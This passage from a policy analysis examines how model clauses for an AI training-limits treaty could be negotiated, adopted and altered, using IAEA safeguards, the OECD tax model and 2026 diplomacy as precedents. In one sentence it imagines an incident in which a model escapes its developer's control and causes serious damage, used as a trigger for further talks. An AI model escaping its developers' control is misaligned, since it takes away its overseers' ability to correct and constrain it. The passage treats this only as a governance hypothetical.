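MIRI's solution goes much further. During the 12 months' notice, a departing state must move all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left. Scher and colleagues say they found no comparable withdrawal terms in earlier treaties. A million H100s cost more than $30 billion at the price they use, about $500,000 for 16. If the United States left, it would have to destroy its hardware or place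 it under control that China had approved. A state that leaves because it distrusts the others will not comply, and the terms will make any state that might want to leave one day reluctant to join.

They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. These would penalise a state for leaving without invading it, but a hacker or a hostile government could use them during a crisis. A more realistic rule would keep declared chips under monitoring for a year or two after withdrawal. It could also require a departing state to return any chips it had received through the agreement. Nuclear suppliers use a similar rule, and American nuclear cooperation agreements typically let the United States demand its exports back if the buyer breaks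 its safeguards commitments.

### Which compliance clauses are likely to be reused

The sentence on extraordinary events is the one most likely to appear in a treaty. American and Chinese officials know it from treaties both countries have joined, and neither country would sign a limit on AI without a right to withdraw. The notice period will probably be between three and 12 months.

A clause allowing requests for clarification with a short deadline also has a good chance of being accepted, because it commits a state only to answer. The United States and China would probably send disputes to a bilateral commission, which could not rule against either of them. Drafters can partly make up for this by adding a published finding of fact and extra inspections that start automatically. These additions have less precedent, so they will be harder to negotiate. Majority voting is more plausible in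 a wider agreement among states without the largest AI companies.

Regular review conferences are common, so negotiators will hardly argue about them. A first agreement is likely to have a fixed term, since both governments would be testing an unfamiliar commitment. The new body Finke proposes, which would set the conditions for relaxing restrictions, could appeal to governments that agree on a pause but not on what would make it safe to resume training.

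The clauses on Protective Actions and on surrendering chips when leaving the treaty are the least likely to survive negotiation. A government frightened enough to want them could threaten sanctions or force without a treaty, and a less frightened one would see them mainly as permission for others to attack it.

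## Getting a model text negotiated and adopted

A good draft has little effect until a body with some authority agrees to negotiate it and has a reason to finish. The IAEA has twice taken a model text through negotiation and adoption, and the OECD has kept one model tax treaty in use for more than sixty years. Their experience suggests what a sponsor of model AI clauses would have to decide, and the diplomacy of late 2026 shows which sponsors are available.

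### The IAEA's first safeguards model

The NPT, which entered into force in March 1970, required parties without nuclear weapons to start negotiating safeguards agreements with the IAEA within 180 days and bring them into force within 18 months after that. The agency's existing rules covered particular plants and shipments, but the NPT required checks on all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. In April 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which then had 25 members, set up a committee to write the terms of the new agreements. Any member of the agency could join, and about fifty did.

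West Germany and Japan had the most bargaining power among the states that expected inspections. Both had signed the NPT but made clear that ratification depended on the inspection terms. Their companies feared that inspectors would leak secrets to American and British competitors, whose plants were exempt from inspection under the treaty. The United States and Britain had tried to address this complaint in 1967 by offering to open their civilian plants to the IAEA.

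The committee met most of these concerns by limiting what inspectors could do. On routine visits they would go to agreed "strategic points" where they could measure the material, and they would check the state's own accounts instead of keeping separate ones. The committee also capped the time they could spend at each plant. For one that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the usual maximum is:

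inspection days per year = 30 × √E

*E* is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, measured in a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. A plant with 1,600 units can receive up to 1,200 person-days of inspection a year. If its owner split the material equally among four plants, each could receive up to 600, for a total of 2,400. A similar formula based on computing capacity would suit an AI agreement, because companies would know the most inspection they could face and have a reason not to spread their chips across many sites.

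The committee finished in March 1971, after more than 80 meetings, and the Board approved its work that spring. The resulting document, INFCIRC/153, sets out what an agreement "should provide" but is not itself a treaty that a state can sign. The Board asked the agency's Director General to use it "as the basis for negotiating" with each NPT party, and Finland signed the first agreement within months. In 1974 the agency's staff turned the document's paragraphs into a standard text.

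### Iraq and the Model Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA visited regularly, in buildings its inspectors had no routine reason to enter. The 1971 limits, which had helped to win over West Germany and Japan, had also made it possible to hide this work.

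In 1993 the agency's staff began a review called Programme 93+2, which aimed to produce proposals within two years, in time for the 1995 conference on extending the NPT. Several governments, including those of Finland and Sweden, let the agency test new methods on their territory, such as wiping surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material too small to see. Negotiators could later discuss the results of these tests as well as predictions.

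The staff then split the proposals by the legal authority each one needed. From 1995, the agency could start using the measures that existing agreements already allowed. The others required new rights, and in June 1996 the Board set up another committee open to all members to negotiate them. About 70 states took part, along with the regional inspectorates of Europe and of Argentina and Brazil. They worked from a draft by the agency's staff.

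States with large nuclear industries objected to reporting research that used no nuclear material. They also worried about trade secrets and constitutional limits on searching private property. Managed access, described earlier, addressed some of these concerns. The same states asked why they should accept more inspections while the nuclear powers accepted none. The Board responded by asking each nuclear power to choose measures from the model to apply to itself, and all five eventually did.

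Sampling air and soil over wide areas was harder to settle because nobody knew whether it would work well enough. Article 9 of the protocol obliges states to allow it, but the agency cannot request it until the Board has approved the method. The same approach would be useful for AI chip checks that engineers are still developing. States could accept rerunning or network fingerprints in principle, and the duty would take effect once a named body approved the procedure. However, requiring later approval can also postpone a measure indefinitely. Decades later, the Board had still not approved wide-area sampling.

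The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 and gave the Director General stricter instructions than in 1971. He was to use it as "the standard", and protocols with states under comprehensive safeguards "shall contain all of the measures" in it. The agency's negotiators therefore had much less freedom to trade clauses away. The Board can still update the protocol's lists of reportable activities and equipment on the advice of an expert group, with changes taking effect four months later.

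Each committee finished drafting in less than a year, but the second started only five years after the discovery in Iraq, and the United States brought its own protocol into force only in 2009. The drafting was fast because both committees had a mandate, a secretariat that understood the technology and an institution ready to use the result. An AI committee would start without such a secretariat or institution.

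### How the OECD keeps its tax model in use

The OECD published its first full draft of a tax convention in 1963 and replaced it in 1977. Since 1992 it has updated the model piece by piece. The November 2025 update covers, among other things, when an employee's home office abroad makes the employer taxable there.

A working party of officials from member countries prepares the changes and often publishes them for comment before the OECD's governing council approves them by consensus. Many of these officials also negotiate treaties or settle disputes under them, so they soon learn which clauses cause trouble. The outside groups that have drafted AI treaties can't learn this way, because nobody has used their texts.

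OECD members can reach consensus partly because they can publish their disagreements. A member that does not accept an article records a reservation. For example, several members reserve the right to tax royalties where they arise, although the model gives that right only to the recipient's country. A member that accepts an article but interprets it differently records an observation on the commentary. Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have also been able to publish their positions.

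A reservation to a model, unlike one to a treaty, has no legal effect, because the model binds nobody. It lets future treaty partners know what to expect. It also has a small drawback for the country that made it, because other members keep the same freedom to depart from the article when they negotiate with that country. A model AI treaty could record disagreements in the same way. If China objected to using the H100 as a unit and the United States objected to counting 8-bit operations at full weight, both objections could be printed next to the definition, so negotiators would know where the difficulties were before they met.

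The OECD asks its members to follow the model when they negotiate, and asks their tax authorities to follow the commentary "as modified from time to time". It therefore considers that new commentary can guide the reading of older treaties, provided the article itself hasn't changed in substance. Some courts have resisted this, since a parliament that ratified a treaty in 1990 could not have approved an explanation written in 2010. The issue would be much more sensitive in arms control, because a commentary that changed how to count reinforcement learning could make a lawful training run illegal. An AI agreement should therefore specify which edition applies and adopt a later one only if the parties accept it.

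Revising a model text does not change treaties that states have already signed. By the 2010s companies were using weaknesses in thousands of older tax treaties, and renegotiating each would have taken decades. About 100 governments and territories therefore negotiated a single convention, completed in 2016, that can amend many bilateral treaties at once. It contains a few minimum standards that every party must meet, and a longer list of optional changes that generally apply to a treaty only if both partners choose them. If an AI agency made separate inspection agreements with dozens of states, it would need a similar way to update them, which would be easier to include from the beginning.

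### What a sponsor of an AI model would have to decide

The IAEA and the OECD each wrote a text that they or their members would use. No existing body is in that position for AI training. The OECD has relevant experience, and legislators have borrowed its definition of AI, but China isn't a member. China's own candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to create on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Washington is very unlikely to let an organisation backed by Beijing write limits for American companies.

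The NPT suggests a way around this. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving the safeguards article blank because they hadn't agreed on it. Neither had to accept the other's draft, and the other delegations had a text to amend. Washington and Beijing could do the same with a short agreement on notifying each other of training runs, even if they left the inspection article blank at first.

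The states that will receive inspectors should help write the text, whoever sponsors it. West Germany and Japan forced awkward compromises on the IAEA, but then joined the system. An AI committee would need the United States and China for the same reason, and also the places that make chips and chip-making machines. China would not accept a Taiwanese delegation, but it might accept a technical committee of experts named as individuals, including some who work in Taiwan.

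The committee also needs a decision rule. Both IAEA committees worked by consensus, which made later acceptance easier but let a few industrial states weaken the text. Consensus can also prevent any agreement. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013 (Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*). In October 2026, seven countries proposed 25 days of meetings in 2027 to negotiate a protocol on these weapons (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A conference the following month only extended the existing talks to 2028 (Berliner Zeitung, *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*).

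Voting would be faster than consensus, but a vote can't bind a government that refuses to sign. A sensible compromise would be to require consensus on the duties and a large majority on the commentary and technical methods, where a single objection is less likely to reflect a vital interest. Outvoted governments could record their disagreement, as OECD members do.

Negotiators of a single treaty can trade one clause for another. China might accept inspections, for example, if the same text relaxed some controls on chips. Separate modules are easier to adopt but give up some of these trades. For AI, the case for modules is stronger because the verification methods are at such different stages of development. A state could accept a register of chips now and decide about rerunning workloads after seeing a trial. The sponsor should make some modules compulsory, as the 2016 tax convention does,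 or governments will choose only the ones that require no change from them.

A commentary would help most with counting training compute. It could give the number of FLOP to declare in worked examples, such as a run that stops and restarts or a model trained partly on another model's answers. American and Chinese engineers could work through these examples without agreeing on a limit. The commentary would be worth publishing even if the rest of the model text remained private.

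### The diplomatic record from September to December 2026

On 22 September the Dutch government released a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland had started the initiative. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the statement asks AI companies to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities pass agreed thresholds.

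This comes closer to a treaty than the other statements of that autumn because it mentions verification and thresholds. But it defines the thresholds by what models can do and does not propose limiting training. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. By late November the number of countries had grown to 32, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

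A French initiative in November gathered some of the missing governments and several companies. Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and Bahrain endorsed its declaration, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere, according to Global News. Under the declaration, which is voluntary, they agreed to share more information, set up early warnings of serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and work on a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News he had no objection to its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

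President Macron said in a video message that accepting the declaration's principles should be a condition for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. If the European Union adopted his idea, the voluntary text would become close to compulsory for companies that sell there. A standard format for risk assessments could then serve as a model clause for reporting, though it would reveal nothing about chips or secret training runs.

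The US-China talks involve the governments that matter most, but they have produced the least text. The White House announced in September that a new dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the countries would set up a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. A short definition of a reportable incident is therefore the first model clause these governments could use.

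On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation at the meeting, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global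 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Trump's words seem to rule out a global agency and any general limit on training while he holds this view. They don't obviously rule out a bilateral arrangement in which each government regulates its own companies. Xi's words are more welcoming but equally vague, and neither leader has accepted inspections. The Chinese position does not amount to support for a treaty like MIRI's.

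US chip controls could hinder an agreement or give Washington something to offer. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Beijing threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). China may see any American request for a chip register as a way to enforce these controls. Washington could offer to license chips if China agreed to declare their location and use, though no government has publicly proposed such a deal.

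The UN held its own summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation, HeadTopics reported. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for the framework.

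The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but there is little sign of an agreement there. In September, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the summit, and they could at least announce that the incident channel is open.

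Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc. The British summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to HuffPost's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*. It starts four days after the one-year deadline Guterres gave states for their framework. Before then, the UN General Assembly will discuss AI informally on 15 December 2026, and the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance is in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A group with a draft to promote would do well to have it ready by May, when governments will still have time to change it.

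### Four routes compared

The table compares the four ways a model text could now move forward. The ratings are judgements based on this record, and a serious accident could change any of them.

| Route | Leverage over frontier training | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | Very high | Fast if both leaders want it, otherwise stalled | Low among states with no say |
| Coalition of other states | Moderate, through markets and chip-making equipment | One to three years for a short text | Fairly high among members; weaker with the leading powers absent |
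| UN body | Low unless the US and China cooperate | Slow | Highest |
| Unofficial expert talks | None directly | Months for a draft or a trial | Depends on the experts and who listens to them |

**US-China talks** are the only route that could limit most frontier training with only two signatories. They would be easy to start, since the two countries already have a dialogue. But they depend heavily on the two presidents and on the state of the countries' trade dispute. A text negotiated in private might also protect the two countries' own companies more than anyone else's safety.

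A coalition could begin without approval from the United States or China. The Netherlands signed both the September statement and the French declaration, and ASML can't export its most advanced machines without a Dutch licence. Japan, which signed the French declaration, is also a major maker of chip-production equipment. This equipment and access to the European market would give the coalition some influence over companies in other countries. Using that influence would be risky because the United States could retaliate against its allies and China would speed up its efforts to make its own machines.

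The coalition could adopt a model treaty for its own members first, with a chip register, incident reports and inspections of a few large data centres. Few of the largest training runs take place in these countries, so this would do little to slow AI development. But it would produce a signed text and some inspection records, which no AI drafter has yet. Negotiators copy signed treaties much more readily than drafts, so the coalition might influence a later US-China agreement more than you would expect from its share of the world's chips.

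**A UN body** would include countries that have chips from neither side but would be affected by the consequences. The Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 was the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in an AI debate, Berliner Zeitung reported. Many of them care more about access than about training limits. In Bridgetown, participants proposed shared regional pools of processors, according to Xinhua. To win UN support, a model text should probably offer such access in return for joining, much as the NPT promised help with civilian nuclear energy.

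The General Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote, so one hostile government can't block it, but the vote wouldn't bind that government. The UN is better suited to endorsing a text that others have negotiated than to working out inspection procedures for American and Chinese data centres.

**Unofficial expert talks** can start at once because nobody has to speak for a government. They differ from public appeals, which can put a subject on the agenda but don't give negotiators a text or evidence of whether a method works. In September 2025, for example, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments are about to miss that deadline.

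Experts can do more by running a trial. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The US government was not a party. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they signed detailed rules for verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The private project weakened the claim that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its tests, though it wasn't the main cause of the 1990 agreement, since relations between the two countries had improved greatly.

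The equivalent for AI might be for an American and a Chinese university to let each other's researchers check the workload of a small cluster. The researchers could test claims from the technical proposals by Shih and colleagues. The governments could still prevent the trial, since it would need permission under export controls and security laws. If it worked, the researchers could give both delegations the same record of how often the checks failed.

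The routes can also be combined. Experts could test and draft the technical annex, a coalition could adopt it for its own data centres, the United States and China could take the parts they needed, and the UN could open the result to everyone else. The order matters because if the text began at the UN, countries would add many unrelated demands before the United States and China had looked at it. But smaller countries would not get the protections they want if the text stayed between those two for long.

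### MIRI's staged path

Scher and colleagues call their full agreement an "end goal" and propose stages that lead to it from the present situation. The incident channel might become something close to the early stage mentioned before, in which the United States and China only notify each other of major training runs.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. That would give Washington and Beijing roughly two years to bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues propose offering other states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctioning those that held out.

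The case for stages is that governments learn whether the checks work before they give up much. In 1995, the IAEA similarly began with measures it already had authority to use and negotiated new rights afterwards. MIRI's early stages would also require much less trust.

But AI development continues during the early stages. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a two-year gap between the first notification and the ban would make the planned limit nine times weaker. The drafters would have to lower the limit before it took effect or accept a smaller safety margin. Scher and colleagues warn that delay could also make monitoring harder as more companies learn to make chips and existing chips spread. Anyone who shares their view of the danger should therefore want short stages.

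The more likely failure is that the process stops after the first stage. Notifications take little effort and let leaders announce success, while each later stage takes more effort and affects more companies. A model text can reduce this risk by stating when the next negotiation must begin, for example: "Within six months of the first exchange of notifications, the Parties shall begin negotiations on Protocol II, using the text annexed to this Agreement." This clause gives officials a date and a draft, as the IAEA's committee had in 1996, without forcing anyone to accept the protocol.

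Governments could also agree in advance that certain evidence, such as an incident in which a model escaped its developer's control and caused serious damage, would require the parties to meet within days to consider the next protocol. Such a meeting could easily end without agreement. The definitions, counting rules and inspection forms should be finished beforehand, and experts can write most of them while governments are still arguing about whether to have a limit.

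## When parties depart from the model

The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol is useful for studying departures because anyone can compare the signed texts with the model to see what each government changed. Some changes were harmless, while others removed nearly everything the model was meant to achieve.

The model itself allows some departures. States under comprehensive safeguards must accept every measure, but the nuclear powers can choose which ones to accept. The foreword also lets other states, in practice India, Israel and Pakistan, adopt whatever measures they are "prepared to accept" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) reports that by 2009, 86 non-nuclear-weapon states had adopted the full model, but none of the five nuclear powers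 had.

### The nuclear powers' versions

The United States copied almost the whole model and added a national-security exclusion. Article 1.b of its protocol, signed in 1998, excludes cases where the IAEA would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related places or information. A second addition extends managed access to such activities.

The US government has "sole discretion" over the exclusion, according to its own analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell, 2002). The exclusion also covers declarations, because the United States reports only unclassified activities that it expects to be able to show inspectors. An excluded building therefore never appears in a declaration, and the IAEA never receives a refusal from which it might infer that the building exists.

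Some qualifications do not appear in the protocol's text. The United States told the IAEA that it expected the agency to request access only where this would help safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) attached two conditions and eight understandings to its approval.

The United States had military secrets to protect and no duty to accept the protocol. The exclusion does little harm in this case, because the NPT allows it to have nuclear weapons and nobody relies on the protocol to find them. The American protocol helps the IAEA develop inspection methods for use in other countries (NTI, 2021).

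Russia's exception is broader, covering anything that would jeopardise its security or "national interest". Russia and China also deleted Articles 4 to 9, which give inspectors all their new access. Both countries report only on activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states, which often report the same things themselves.

| Party | In force | Declarations | New access for inspectors | General exception |
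|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states | April 2004 | All, divided between the state and Euratom | Full | None |
| United States | January 2009 | All categories, minus excluded activities | Full, minus excluded activities | Direct national security significance |
| Britain and France | April 2004 | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | Partial | None |
| Russia | October 2007 | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | None | Security or national interest |
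| China | March 2002 | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | None | None |
| India | July 2014 | Nuclear exports | None | Activities outside its safeguards agreement |

The text comparisons used for trade treaties would score the American protocol as almost identical to the model and the Chinese one as much less similar. Yet Uribe and colleagues note that the United States could in theory use its exclusion to block the new inspections entirely. The protocols still differ in practice, because the United States can allow more inspections whenever it likes, while China would first have to agree to new articles.

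### India's narrower protocol

India never joined the NPT, but in 2008 it wanted to buy foreign reactors and fuel. A 2006 US law required "substantial progress" towards an additional protocol before nuclear trade could begin. *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* (Crail, 2009) reports that in September 2008 India sent the IAEA a list of the measures it would accept, and the agency drafted the protocol from that list.

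India agreed to report its nuclear exports, but not its imports, uranium mining or fuel-cycle research. It accepted none of the new inspections. Under its terms, the protocol will also "not hinder or otherwise interfere" with activities outside India's safeguards agreement. India had already won almost the same wording in paragraph 5 of that agreement, which probably made it harder to refuse in the protocol.

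The IAEA's board received the draft of India's additional protocol on 26 February 2009 and approved it on 3 March. Arms Control Law's *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?* (2014) quotes a leaked American cable that called the draft weaker than Russia's and China's protocols. The cable also reported that IAEA safeguards and legal staff feared it would set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil. India signed the protocol in May 2009, and it entered into force on 25 July 2014. The IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014) counted India among 124 states with additional protocols, so the total is a poor measure of how much access inspectors have.

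India could depart so far because the model let it choose its measures and because the main suppliers had already exempted it from their trade ban. The American requirement did not help much, since it covered progress towards a protocol but did not name the articles the protocol had to contain. If an AI treaty offers chips in return for inspections, the suppliers should name the articles they expect and deliver the chips only once those articles are in force.

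### Fewer duties for states with little nuclear material

Safeguards paperwork makes little sense for a country with no reactors, so in 1974 the IAEA published a standard "small quantities protocol" that suspends most of the detailed procedures in a safeguards agreement. A state could use it if it had no nuclear material in a facility and stayed below certain limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Ten tonnes is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" for natural uranium, roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb.

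The old text let states keep these small holdings without reporting them, and suspended the IAEA's right to inspect. The agency could therefore do little to check whether a state still qualified. By September 2005, 76 states had such protocols in force (IAEA 2005).

On 20 September 2005 the board kept the arrangement but changed its terms, according to *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (IAEA, 2006). States with an existing or planned facility could no longer use it. The others had to report all their nuclear material, and inspectors regained the right to visit them. They also had to tell the agency as soon as they decided to build a facility, whereas the old text let them wait until six months before nuclear material arrived.

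But the board could impose the new text only on future protocols, and existing ones needed each state's consent. Saudi Arabia, which had signed the old version in June 2005, kept those terms while it built a research reactor and gave them up only at the end of 2024. A reduced-duty clause for AI should therefore expire after a few years unless the parties renew it, so that a mistake in the first version doesn't last for decades.

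### Regional inspectors

States that already have inspectors don't want a second group to duplicate the work. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, had been checking its members' nuclear material for years before the NPT. Its non-nuclear-weapon members accepted every measure in the Model Additional Protocol but split the reporting with Euratom. Euratom reports on uranium mines and most nuclear material, the states report on research and equipment, and both report on buildings and some waste. An extra annex explains who does what. The IAEA receives as much information as it would from any other state.

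Brazil and Argentina created a joint inspectorate, ABACC, in 1991. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Both countries and ABACC have an agreement with the IAEA that took effect in 1994. It follows the IAEA's older safeguards model and lets the IAEA reach its own conclusions.

This arrangement would be promising for the United States and China, since each side would have its own people in the other's data centres. But a regional system can become a reason to refuse later standards. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has concluded an additional protocol, and in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to accept their regional arrangement for the time being when considering sales of sensitive technology. A similar clause for AI should let the central body take its own measurements and require regional inspectors to adopt new methods when everyone else does.

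### Iran's provisional application

Iran accepted the standard text of the protocol but never ratified it. Article 17(b) lets a state apply the protocol provisionally before it enters into force, and Iran began doing so on 16 January 2016, as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the protocol, and the government stopped on 23 February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). Because the protocol had never entered into force, Iran didn't have to withdraw from it.

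The NPT does require Iran to keep its ordinary safeguards agreement. Even so, after Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran enacted a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Under the law, every inspection needs approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025). In September the two sides agreed on steps to resume inspections under Iran's new internal procedures. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* notes that these steps did not amend the safeguards agreement. Iran then said it would suspend these steps when UN sanctions returned later that month, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025).

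A state that doubts the other side will keep its commitments can depart from a model without changing its text. Provisional application would still be useful for AI, because the US Senate can take years to approve a treaty. The clause should require several months' notice before a state stops provisional application, and parties should check whether domestic law lets another official block inspections.

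### What investment and tax treaties add

A lawsuit can change the terms a country offers, as happened with India's investment treaties. In 2011 arbitrators ordered India to pay an Australian mining company, White Industries, about A$4 million because its courts had spent more than nine years on a commercial claim. The sum was small, but other investors then brought their own claims. India adopted a stricter model in 2015 and then gave notice to end treaties with 58 countries. The new model requires foreign investors to spend at least five years in Indian courts before they can go to arbitration.

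India's 2018 treaty with Belarus kept the five-year wait, but its 2024 treaty with the United Arab Emirates reduced it to three years. The Emirates invest far more in India than Belarus does, so bargaining power is a likely explanation, though two treaties are too few to prove it.

A state may narrow its model treaty even if it hasn't lost a case. The Canadian company Methanex sought about $970 million from the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement and eventually lost. While that case and others were pending, the United States narrowed the protections in its 2004 model investment treaty. If an AI inspection led to a false accusation or a leaked training method, governments would probably narrow the inspection clause in their next agreement, even if the first agreement had worked well overall.

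Domestic law can also force a departure. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so its tax treaties contain a "saving clause" that preserves its right to do so. The OECD added a similar clause for residents to its model tax treaty in 2017, so a departure can later improve the standard text. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires official approval before a company gives data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement, and Beijing might want the same rule for inspectors. Approving a whole class of records at once would do little harm, but requiring separate approval for each request would let officials block an inspection by not responding.

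### How to tell when a clause has lost its purpose

The most useful test of a departure is whether another party could still discover the breach that the clause was meant to reveal. Euratom's division of reporting and the revised small quantities protocol both pass. The old version of the protocol failed because the IAEA couldn't check whether a state deserved its exemption. The result depends on the treaty as well as the clause's wording. A national-security exclusion that does little harm in the American nuclear protocol could ruin a treaty meant to limit American and Chinese AI training, because a breach might occur in a secret military data centre.

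An exclusion is much less dangerous if it has a maximum size, an end date or a duty to record each use. The American chip export rule of November 2026 exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but a company that relies on this exemption must file a notice. The nuclear exclusion has no such requirement, so outsiders can't tell how often the United States uses it.

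Clauses that let a state refuse access need similar care. The Model Additional Protocol lets a state say it can't provide access to certain places, but the state must then make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. If negotiators delete that duty, inspectors can ask for access but have no right to it. A phrase such as "subject to national procedures" can have the same effect, as Iran's 2025 law shows.

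Undefined terms are harder to notice because they often sound strict. "National interest" could cover protecting a company's profits or sparing a minister embarrassment. In an AI clause, "significant training run" has no clear meaning without a numerical threshold, and "military system" could include a general-purpose model that an army rents for office work.

A missing annex can delay a duty indefinitely. When the board approved India's protocol, India had not yet given the IAEA the list of plants that its safeguards agreement would cover, and monitoring could not begin without it. The 1971 safeguards model handles a related problem better. It sets a 90-day target for agreeing on detailed arrangements, but lets the agency apply the main procedures from the day the agreement enters into force. Until the parties have chosen inspection points, inspectors can go wherever the first report indicates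 nuclear material is present. An AI treaty could likewise set a default threshold and inspection procedure that apply until the parties agree on the annex.

The signed text does not show which of the model's articles the parties deleted, so readers need to compare it with the model. They should also ask for side letters and national legislation.

### How AI states would probably change a model

The United States and China would almost certainly ask to exclude military computing. Their nuclear protocols with the IAEA contain similar exclusions, but the IAEA was not checking whether either country was building weapons. Under a treaty that limits their own training runs, they could keep what military computers do secret and still declare the computers' locations, chip counts and electricity use. Purely military sites might also need a cap on the number of chips, because inspectors would have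 little chance to see what those chips were training.

States that make chips would worry more about their customers and manufacturing secrets. They might offer to report only exports of finished chips, and not domestic sales or production totals, much as India reports only nuclear exports. Other parties could not then compare the number of chips leaving a factory with the number arriving at data centres. A factory could report how many working chips it produced without revealing what share were defective.

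States that host foreign-owned data centres have less control over the hardware than the owners do, so they might prefer to declare only domestic companies' sites and leave the rest to the owners' governments. States with few chips would ask for reduced duties, and many should get them. A country with one university cluster doesn't need an inspectorate, but it should have to report the cluster and any decision to build a large data centre.

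### The November 2026 chip rules

A tracking clause would also have to work alongside American export controls. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect three days later.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so:

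12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

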